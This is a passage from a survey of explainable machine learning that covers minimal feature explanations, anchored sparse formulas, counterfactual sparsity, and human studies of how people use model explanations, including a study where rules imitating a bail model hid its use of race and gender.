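In the exclusive-or column, a method that adds one feature at a time would find that neither a nor b helps on its own, and might stop there. If a third feature c added a little to the score independently, the best single feature would be c, but the best pair would be a and b. Ranking the features once and keeping the top K therefore does not always give the best set of K. In the 2021 paper, Macdonald and colleagues let the user set the number of features directly, which avoids tuning a penalty until the explanation has the right length. A solution found for one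 length may be poor at another, so they also propose combining the solutions for several lengths into a single ranking.

Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical in general. Macdonald and colleagues considered yes/no classifiers of on/off inputs and asked whether some set of at most k features preserves the output with probability at least δ. When δ is at least one half and less than 1, this problem is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines searching with counting. With 100 features there are about 75 million sets of five, and an exhaustive search would have to count, for each set, how many of the 2⁹⁵ ways of filling in the other features preserve the output.

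Even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Listing all d features is already within a factor of d, so a fast method can't guarantee a much better result.

The proof builds a classifier from a logic puzzle. The classifier takes on/off inputs and outputs 1 if its main inputs solve the puzzle or if every input in a long extra row is on. If the puzzle has a solution, a fairly short explanation can fix the inputs that produce it. Otherwise, an explanation must fix nearly the whole row to preserve the output. An algorithm that could reliably distinguish these two lengths could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution, and the puzzle can be any instance of a problem known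 to be hard.

This is a worst-case result about classifiers built to be difficult, and the halving model shows that some cases are easy. But it does mean that a long explanation does not prove a long one was necessary, because the method may have missed a smaller set of features.

Macdonald and colleagues gave each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1, and minimised the distortion plus a penalty on total relevance. They estimated the distortion by tracking an approximate mean and variance through the layers of the network. On 50 handwritten digits, sending pixels in order of relevance reduced distortion faster than the orders from seven other methods, including LIME and SHAP. On 50 colour photographs, distortion fell fastest with their method when few pixels were sent, but their method did not have the lowest distortion at every size, so the best method can depend on the length allowed. The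 test favours their method because it measures the same quantity that the method minimises.

### Short formulas that match the output

Koriche and colleagues returned to linear explanations and added a condition that rules out errors like the 0.525 above. Their formula may have at most K non-zero weights, and it must reproduce the model's output exactly at the explained input. They call this second condition anchoring. With features coded as +1 or −1 and outputs between −1 and 1, it is

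w · x = f(x)

where w is the list of weights. An intercept counts as one of the K.

They distinguish two kinds of error:

fidelity error: F = E[¼ (w · z − f(z))²]

relevance error: R = E[¼ (f(z) − f(x))², given that w · z = w · x]

The fidelity error compares the formula with the model over the whole neighbourhood. The relevance error, R, covers only the altered inputs z for which the formula gives the same result as for x. For a yes/no classifier, R is the share of these inputs that the model classifies differently from x. The 2% refusal rate among similar applicants in the earlier loan example is a relevance error.

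A reader of a short explanation will probably care more about R, because it concerns cases that match the stated reasons. But minimising it is NP^PP-hard when the model is a neural network. F is an ordinary average that anyone can estimate by sampling, and Koriche and colleagues proved that it limits R. They use a neighbourhood in which each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). At σ = 0 that is one half, and at σ = 1 it is about 73%. The bound is

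R ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^K · F

The proof is short. Any altered input that keeps all the named features is a lookalike, so lookalikes make up at least (1 + e^−σ)^−K of the neighbourhood. Anchoring makes the formula's result equal to f(x) on every lookalike, so both errors measure the same difference there. At worst, all the fidelity error falls on the lookalikes, and averaging over them alone multiplies it by at most (1 + e^−σ)^K. For K = 5 this factor is 32 at σ = 0, about 4.8 at σ = 1 and about 1.3 at σ = 3. The guarantee is therefore useful for short explanations of narrow neighbourhoods, but it weakens as the explanation gets longer or the neighbourhood gets wider.

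The bound works in one direction only, as the exclusive-or shows. With its score recoded as +1 and −1, σ = 0, and the input with a on and b off, a formula with weights of ½ on a and −½ on b is anchored. Its only lookalike is the input itself, so R is 0, but its fidelity error is 0.375. A formula with an intercept of ½ and a weight of ½ on a alone has the same fidelity error, but half of its lookalikes get the opposite answer, so F gives no reason to prefer the first formula.

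Koriche and colleagues offer two algorithms for minimising F on a sample of altered inputs. The first uses a mixed-integer solver, which chooses the features and their weights together and can prove that no better formula exists for the sample. The second, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and then moves to the nearest anchored formula with at most K weights. Its theoretical guarantee is very loose, at about 516 times the best fidelity error when K = 5 and σ = 1, but in the experiments its average error on each dataset was never more than 6% above the solver's.

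### What five features cost on real data

The experiments used small neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. Koriche and colleagues explained ten inputs from each dataset, with K = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 altered copies. They also ran LIME and a relaxed version of the solver that limits the total size of the weights instead of their number. The relaxed version used between 13 and about 1,400 features, depending on the dataset, so it gives an idea of how well a long anchored formula can do. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

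| Dataset | On/off features | F, solver, five features | F, LIME, five features | F, relaxed solver, no limit on number | R, solver | R, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult (income) | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.124 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
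| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer drug response | 1,652 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

The difference between the solver's column and the relaxed solver's is an estimate of how much fidelity was lost by keeping the explanation short. The loss was small on Credit Approval, where 84% of the error remained without any limit on the number of features. Most of that remaining error presumably comes from fitting a straight-line formula to a classifier that jumps between two answers. The loss was much larger on the cancer data, where the limit raised the error from 0.003 to 0.018. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is a typical miss of about 0.27 instead of 0.11.

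LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the solver when both used the same number of features. It could do so only by breaking the anchoring rule, which it broke for all 160 inputs. Its average gap from the model's output ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on Nomao. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, which is enough to put the input in the wrong class. LIME's advantage in fidelity grew with the gap (correlation 0.92).

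The order reversed for relevance error, where LIME did worse than the solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. LIME's error was typically 1.3 times the solver's. Results varied widely between inputs, so the consistent direction across datasets is better evidence than the figure for any single dataset.

Koriche and colleagues then varied K from 1 to 8 on four datasets. The relevance error of both their algorithms fell with every added feature. This was not guaranteed, because each extra feature also loosens the theoretical bound by a factor of 1.37 at σ = 1. LIME's error was higher at every K, by a factor of about 1.3 on California Housing and a dataset of student grades, and about 1.5 on Adult. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, LIME's error did not fall steadily, and at K = 8 it was roughly four times the solver's. More data did not help LIME.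 On all four datasets, the anchored methods had a lower relevance error with 100 altered copies than LIME had with 100,000.

These comparisons favour anchored explanations because they measure relevance error, which Koriche and colleagues set out to reduce. They also split an attribute such as income into four bands, each with its own switch, and flip the switches independently, so the neighbourhood can include impossible applicants who are in two income bands at once or in none. Errors on these applicants may not matter. K counts switches, so an explanation with five entries may describe only two or three attributes that a person would recognise.

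### Why methods need the same length

The experiments also included MAPLE, a method that fits a local linear formula and uses a random forest to determine which altered inputs count as close. MAPLE doesn't limit the length of its explanations. It returned a single weight on one dataset and an average of 598 on another, with wide variation between inputs. Its fidelity error on Musk was 0.095, which looks better than the solver's 0.124 with five features.

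That comparison is weak evidence of which method chooses features better. The best fit with six features is never worse than the best fit with five, because the sixth weight can always be zero. A method that may use more features therefore has an advantage unrelated to how well it chooses them, and the reader has a longer explanation to read. Koriche and colleagues left MAPLE out of the tests that varied K for this reason. Still, using more features does not guarantee a good fit. On Credit Approval, MAPLE's fidelity error was 0.284, more than twice that of either five-feature method.

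SHAP is awkward to compare fairly with other methods at equal length because it scores every feature. Its list has to be shortened, and the remaining scores no longer add up to the model's output. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) measured this effect in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which introduced a set of tests called LEAF. In their main example, a random forest uses ten features to predict whether a person often consumes caffeine. For one person, the model's score was 0.72, while SHAP's base score and four largest contributions added up to 0.67.

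For the same person, with four features each, LEAF gave these averages:

| Measure (1 is best) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity: agreement with the model on altered inputs (F1) | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance: 1 minus the error at the input itself | 0.78 | 0.949 |

LIME was better in the neighbourhood and SHAP was better at its centre, the same division that appeared with anchoring. Amparore and colleagues warn that their measure of local fidelity could favour methods like LIME, because they drew the altered inputs the way LIME draws its own. They also had to turn SHAP's scores into a formula by dividing each score by the distance between the feature's value and its background value. This can give a very large weight to a feature close to its background value, which may have lowered SHAP's fidelity further.

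They repeated the measurements on 100 people with six kinds of classifier and three values of K. Allowing more features did not noticeably improve local fidelity over this range. LIME's fidelity was high for linear and logistic models and for random forests. For a neural network and a support vector classifier, both methods did very poorly at every length. Longer explanations should have helped if brevity were the main problem, so the explanations' linear form is a more likely cause.

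### What interactions can add

A formula can recover some of the fidelity it loses because of its form by including interactions, which are terms that depend on two or more features together. For example, if features a and b and the score are coded as +1 and −1, the exclusive-or equals −ab, so adding this one product term raises the variation captured from 0% to 100%.

The four-feature model from the discussion of fidelity tests, 0.5 (a OR b) + 0.5 (c AND d), is a less extreme case. If every setting is equally likely, each of the four features alone accounts for one sixth of the variation, as does each of the two products, ab and cd.

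| Terms in the explanation | Number of terms | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| Any two features | 2 | 33% |
| a, b, c, d | 4 | 67% |
| a, b, c, d, ab, cd | 6 | 100% |

An explanation limited to separate features can capture at most two thirds, whatever its weights. The two extra terms remove the remaining error, but they are harder to read than the others because they make the effect of a depend on b.

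Koriche and colleagues propose extending their method in this way. In their coding, a product of features is also +1 or −1, so both algorithms could treat it as another feature. The guarantee would weaken, because a formula with K pairs can depend on 2K features. At K = 5 and σ = 1, the factor in the bound would rise from about 4.8 to about 23. The search would also grow, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. They leave this extension to future work, so their experiments do not measure how much error it would remove on real data.

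### Decisions that a few changes can reverse

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that short explanations don't have to give up any fidelity, because a few features can often account for a decision completely, even if the model uses many. A bank might refuse a large loan because the applicant has no credit history, and nothing else in the application could have outweighed that.

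The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares an input with a reference, such as the average of the people who got the opposite decision. It has two main versions. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the input's features that must change to their reference values to reverse the decision. SEV⁺ starts from the reference and is the smallest number of features that must change to the input's values to produce the input's original decision.

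In one example, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants a loan of more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference person, who is rated low risk, has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference person the larger loan makes them high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. No single change makes the applicant low risk, but reducing the loan and changing either the housing or the education is enough. SEV⁻ is therefore 2, with two equally short explanations.

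A breadth-first search computes both values by changing each feature alone, then every pair, then every set of three, until the decision reverses. With 20 features, testing all sets of up to three takes 1,350 model evaluations. The answer is exact for the chosen reference because the search runs the model on each altered input.

Sun and colleagues found low SEVs in models that had not been trained to have them. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the averages for four kinds of model ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 for SEV⁺ and from 1.29 to 1.74 for SEV⁻. The average SEV⁻ was higher, about 4, on home-equity loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Attribution scores were poor at identifying these short sets of features. On a COMPAS model with seven features, reversing a decision by changing features in order of their LIME or SHAP importance required changing about half of the features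 on average.

They also trained models to have lower values. For SEV⁻, the added loss is

(1/n⁺) Σ max(minⱼ g(xᵢ with feature j at its reference value), T)

where g is the model's predicted probability, T is the threshold for a positive decision, and the sum covers the n⁺ inputs that the model classifies as positive. For each one, the inner minimum finds the single change that lowers the probability most. Once that change brings the probability below T, the loss stops falling, so training moves on to inputs that still need two or more changes. A similar loss lowers SEV⁺.

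On the Adult data, the average SEV⁺ of a logistic regression was 2.30 with an ordinary penalty on its weights and 1.00 with the new loss, with a negligible difference in accuracy. The trained model had no zero weights, so even a model that uses every feature can make decisions that have short explanations. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and sex on COMPAS, the new loss reduced accuracy more noticeably, from 68% to 65%. It also reduced the average value from 3.20 to 1.28 and the share of decisions that no permitted change could reverse from 34% to 3%.

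SEV avoids the trade-off because its claim is narrower than an attribution's. Suppose the model with 100 equal weights refuses anyone with more than 50 features on, and all features are off in the reference. For a person with 51 on, turning any one of them off reverses the decision, so SEV⁻ is 1. This value is accurate, although five features still capture only 5% of the variation in the score. If all 100 are on, SEV⁻ is 50. SEV⁻ depends heavily on how close the input is to the threshold, and it does not describe what the model would do after other changes.

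The narrower claim is the useful one for some readers. In the earlier loan example, a search for SEV⁻ would have identified the applicant's use of existing credit, which the two-reason notice left out.

The result still depends on the reference. In a later paper, *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) point out that the value tends to be small when the reference is far from the input, because each change is then large. They describe a 21-year-old who learns that a credit history of 15 years instead of three would reverse a refusal. The explanation names only one feature and is faithful to the model, but it describes an impossible case, because the applicant would have needed credit at the age of six. They propose using several references, each at the centre of a group of similar people, which brings the reference closer but can make the explanation longer.

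If training for a low SEV⁻ makes it possible to reverse nearly every refusal with one change, then one wrong entry in the same field can also cause a refusal. Sun and colleagues suggest that lenders use SEV⁻ to see how fragile their decisions are. Used this way, a value of 1 indicates a fragile decision as well as a short explanation.

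## What people learn from short, faithful or sensible explanations

Most people want an explanation to help them do something. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, a doctor wants to know when to overrule a model, and a developer wants to find a fault. On this view, fidelity, sparsity and plausibility matter only to the extent that they help people do these things, and we should judge an explanation by giving it to people and measuring what they can do with it.

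Researchers measure the effects of explanations in several ways. In forward simulation, people use the explanation to predict the model's output for an input. Other experiments test whether people follow the model when it is right, notice its mistakes, or make better decisions in their own work. Some only ask people whether they trust the model. An explanation can improve results on one of these measures and worsen them on another.

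### A useful explanation that is wrong about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating people's performance as evidence of fidelity. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model sorts reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 out of 100 right. Someone who accepts every output is right 80 times, while someone who finds highlighted punctuation suspicious and reverses those outputs is right all 100 times. The heat map improves the second person's decisions even though the highlighted words and punctuation had nothing to do with the outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance shows only that explanations tend to look more plausible when the model is right.

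Forward simulation has the same weakness. People who can judge the reviews themselves could predict all 100 outputs by assuming that the model's output matches their own judgment when the explanation highlights words and differs from it when the explanation highlights commas.

People who judge explanations by their use can defend this heat map as useful, but a plain warning would do the same job, because the designers would need to know which outputs were wrong to make the heat map. The heat map also fails when a task depends on the model's reasons. For example, a developer could not fix the model's errors by removing the highlighted words from the training data.

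### Short models and long ones

In the largest experiments on length, described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression simple enough to show in full. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so differences in people's behaviour on those apartments had to come from the presentation.

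People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other people followed those of the hidden eight-feature model. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

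Seeing the model's weights made it harder for people to correct one kind of mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The second and third bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that price. In the first two experiments, people who could see the bathroom weight reduced the price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the weight could have helped them spot the problem.

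| Experiment | People recruited | Design | Were mistakes harder to correct with visible weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices; people guess the model's prediction first | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices scaled to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimate every price before they hear of the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; some people get a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

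Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people looked closely at each apartment before they saw any weights, and in the fourth, a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Another possible cause was that people in the first two experiments had just guessed the model's high prediction and stayed close to their guess. The fourth experiment left out the guess and the harm still appeared, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

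In an unplanned analysis of their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight of the model's weights did worse than people who saw a shorter list or no weights. They were worse at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

Random assignment and large samples make these experiments good evidence about the effects of presentation. They do not test the effect of what a short explanation of a complicated model leaves out, because the two weights and the intercept fully described the two-feature model. People could also see six facts about each apartment that this model ignored, so some may have thought it crude, which could help explain why they did not follow it more closely.

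### The cost of reading

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much effort it takes to read explanations of different lengths. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. People then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether a change to the alien's circumstances would alter the recommendation.

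Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurred in several rules, added about six seconds. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined the concept under its own name than when they repeated the conditions in full.

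This complicates the advice to shorten explanations by grouping features. A lender's label "credit history" probably doesn't slow applicants much because they already know the phrase. An invented label such as "stability index" could make the list slower to read even though it is shorter.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed a set of practice questions and did not stop for long on any one question. These people apparently took more time over harder explanations rather than making more mistakes. An applicant reading a refusal letter might not take the extra time. The hardest questions were about what would happen after a change, which is what a rejected applicant needs to work out. People took longer and made more errors on these than on questions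 that asked for a prediction.

Some evidence favours longer explanations. Lage and colleagues describe a qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied whether explanations of a recommendation system contained "nothing but the truth" and whether they contained "the whole truth". Completeness, the second property, was important for forming an accurate picture of the system. This is compatible with the apartment experiments, because learning how a system works in general is a different task from noticing that one apartment has too many bathrooms. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. With short explanations or none, people avoided that problem but trusted the system less.

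### How accurate an explanation has to be

To test whether fidelity helps people, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping everything else the same. This is difficult with real models because two explanation methods usually differ in appearance and length as well as fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the model and its explanations.

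In one experiment, 200 people saw jagged curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 30 of them. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heat map to find the added one. The heat map showed where to look but did not reveal the class.

Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. Each person saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

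| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy in forward simulation | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The 6.6-point fall from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a 14.8-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The 8.1-point fall from 85% to 70% was statistically significant.

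Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between 70% and 55% overlap, and they interpret the results as evidence of a threshold somewhere above 70%. A simpler explanation is that people were already only 4.4 points above guessing at 70% overlap, so accuracy had almost no room to fall unless the heat maps misled them. Baer and colleagues wanted to rule out a ten-point fall, which was more than twice the room available. An easier task might have shown a further decline.

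The averages also combine very different individual results. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many others did little better than guess. When the heat maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right, so fewer people worked out how to use the less accurate explanations. Some people also predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 successful people, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported none.

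People were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed at 55% overlap, where their accuracy was close to guessing. Their ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, but otherwise mostly correlated little or not at all. Satisfaction surveys are therefore least informative when the explanations are inaccurate.

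### Why earlier studies found no clear link

Baer and colleagues review three earlier image studies in which higher fidelity scores were not reliably associated with better performance. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how well people and a model classified images together. People often succeeded even when the heat map highlighted the wrong area, presumably because they could recognise the object without it. Colin and colleagues used forward simulation and found no clear link either. On some of their datasets, people did worse with explanations that scored higher. Kares and colleagues compared three methods and found that the best one depended on whether they judged by fidelity scores, people's performance or people's opinions.

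These studies were closer to practice because they used real explanation methods. But the methods differed in several ways at once and their fidelity scores were often similar, so a small benefit of fidelity could easily have gone unnoticed. The curves gave a clearer result because people could not solve them by eye and the differences in fidelity were large.

However, the experiment used no real model, and 85% overlap with a known region has no equivalent in sufficiency, comprehensiveness or LIME's loss. A developer whose method improves one of those scores by 15% therefore cannot infer that users will predict the model better. Every group also saw a heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

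### What readers do with the scores

A correct heat map was not enough for about half the people who saw one, so we also need to know how people use explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs from tables of five features. Some saw signed attributions, with a bar pointing towards one class or the other. Others saw only the size of each attribution, and only for features that supported the output.

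Everyone who saw signed attributions added up the bars, often looking only at the largest. Suppose alcohol content adds 0.30 towards "good wine", sulphates add 0.10 and vinegar taint takes away 0.15. The total of 0.25 points to "good wine". Without directions, a reader sees 0.30 for alcohol and 0.10 for sulphates but does not know which class they support. Students who saw bars without directions used several methods. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the largest features, and some guessed the missing directions and then added. A few looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine. Others gave up on the explanation and relied on one or two features that had seemed to matter before.

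Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these methods into CoAX, a computer model of users that stores past examples, forgets some and compares new inputs with the rest. They then tested 335 people online and identified which method best matched each person's answers. When people saw the unsigned scores, 22% to 35% of their test sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched the method that ignored the explanation.

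In general, people predicted better with signed attributions than with no explanation. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because someone can add up the SHAP scores and recover much of the output without learning anything about wine or the model. Better evidence comes from the tests without explanations, where people who had practised with either kind of explanation generally did better than people who had never seen one, although the results varied between datasets. The people who had practised had apparently learned something about the model that they could use later.

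CoAX closely reproduced the groups' average accuracy and fitted individual answers better than three standard machine-learning models. But two of those models did better than CoAX on signed attributions when the measure of fit penalized extra parameters. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran simulated users on tables with one to nine features. As the number of features increased, accuracy fell without an explanation and rose with signed attributions. The rise would favor longer explanations, but simulated users who add every bar do not get bored or overwhelmed like the people who saw eight apartment weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present such results as hypotheses to test on people.

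### Sensible features and misplaced trust

An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly, look sensible and still hide what the model does. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should use. The students wanted previous jail time and failures to appear in court included, and race and gender left out.

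Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. They also built three sets of rules that imitated the model. These rules described the whole model instead of scoring the features of one case, but they raise the same problem as an attribution. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

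| What the student saw | Race and gender listed? | Features the students wanted listed? | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap between the upper two rows and the lower two is too large to put down to chance. Leaving out the objectionable features accounted for most of the increase in trust. Adding the wanted ones may have raised it further, though the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to chance in groups this small.

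The rules could imitate the model without mentioning race because other features stood in for it, as income did for ethnicity in the earlier credit example. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the imitation can be perfect if an acceptable feature always has the same value as the forbidden one. Only a test that changes the forbidden feature alone could then expose the deception.

Forward simulation would not have exposed the problem, because someone who applied the misleading rules would have predicted the model's output correctly for about 98% of defendants. In a follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six students query the model interactively, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one student trusted the model.

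The experiment measured what students said about trust, not how they would have used a real system. It is strong evidence that trust depends on which features an explanation includes, but it gives no reason to leave out sensible features that the model really uses.

### Building the model from features people understand

A developer can make explanations more accessible without misdescribing the model by training it on features that readers understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers who leave a phone company and the other about whether a patient smokes. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five best-understood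 features from a slightly longer list of informative ones. On the smoking data, age and weight replaced serum creatinine and a liver enzyme.

The choice changed balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by less than 0.2 percentage points on either dataset. Cutting the list to five features seems to have hurt performance much more on the smoking data. A model with all 24 features had reached 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for both short models, although Rossberg and colleagues had not tuned the longer model in the same way. There was no such loss on the phone data.

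Sixty people then chose between sentences based on SHAP scores from the two models. They preferred the one with understandable features in an estimated 64.5% of choices on the phone data and about 71.5% on the smoking data. A separate group of 59 people rated the sentences one at a time, and the differences were not significant. Rossberg and colleagues note that they measured how well people felt they understood, and that actual understanding should also be tested. A feature can also be easy to understand without being a plausible reason, as with height on the smoking data.

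Short lists can also contain sensible features that are wrong. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied image models that first score a list of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then classify the picture from those scores. Such a model can be accurate and use very few concepts even though many of the concepts it marks as present are not in the picture. Panousis and Marcos propose a measure that combines accuracy and sparsity with the share of chosen concepts that are in the picture. In their human study, this measure matched people's trust better than the standard measures did. Given the bail experiment, though, a close match with trust is weak evidence by itself that a measure is good.

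### Fraud analysts at work

Most of these experiments used volunteers and artificial tasks. Testing professionals on real cases is harder, and it is easy to credit an explanation with a benefit that came from the model. In a 2018 trial by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better when they saw a model's prediction with an explanation than when they saw neither. No group saw the prediction alone, so the results don't show whether the explanation helped.

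*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, AAAI 2024) included that comparison. Three professional analysts reviewed real online purchases for fraud and could approve each one, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They saw 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. The first condition showed only the transaction data, and the second added the model's risk score. The other five also highlighted six features, chosen by LIME, by TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models), by TreeInterpreter, at random, or for their irrelevance. The irrelevant features included the last two digits of a computer's network address.

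Accuracy was a poor measure of success because mistakes have different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With their estimates of the costs, it is

regret = (0.8 · B + 3 · A) / (4 · L)

B is the value of legitimate purchases that the analysts blocked, A is the value of frauds they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate purchases. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase therefore costs $80, and approving a $100 fraud costs $300. The first figure is below $100 because some customers will pay another way. The 4 in the denominator includes the customer's expected future purchases.

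| Shown with the transaction data | Regret | Average time per decision | Accuracy | Frauds detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Model's score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
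| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The model's score made the analysts much faster. Explanations did not improve their decisions on any measure, and TreeSHAP slowed them by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Their decisions were about equally good with real explanations and with random or irrelevant ones, even though they could tell the difference. They reported more confidence with real explanations and rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant.

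Jesus and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested the same three explanation methods with the same three analysts, and attributed an increase in accuracy to the explanations. Their experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, whereas about 15% are fraudulent in practice. It also did not account for the value of each purchase or let analysts pass on a doubtful case. The benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues changed these features, but they changed several at once, so it is unclear which one mattered most.

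The result applies to one company and three analysts. Failing to find a benefit does not prove that there is none, and a difference of one or two points in regret could be valuable to a large shop. The order of the conditions may also have mattered, because TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features came last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore the highlighting. The company's system also decides the clearest cases automatically and leaves the analysts mostly intermediate scores, and explanations may help less when the model's prediction is uncertain.

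In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that relevant information was easier to find, which might have made up for some of the lost time.
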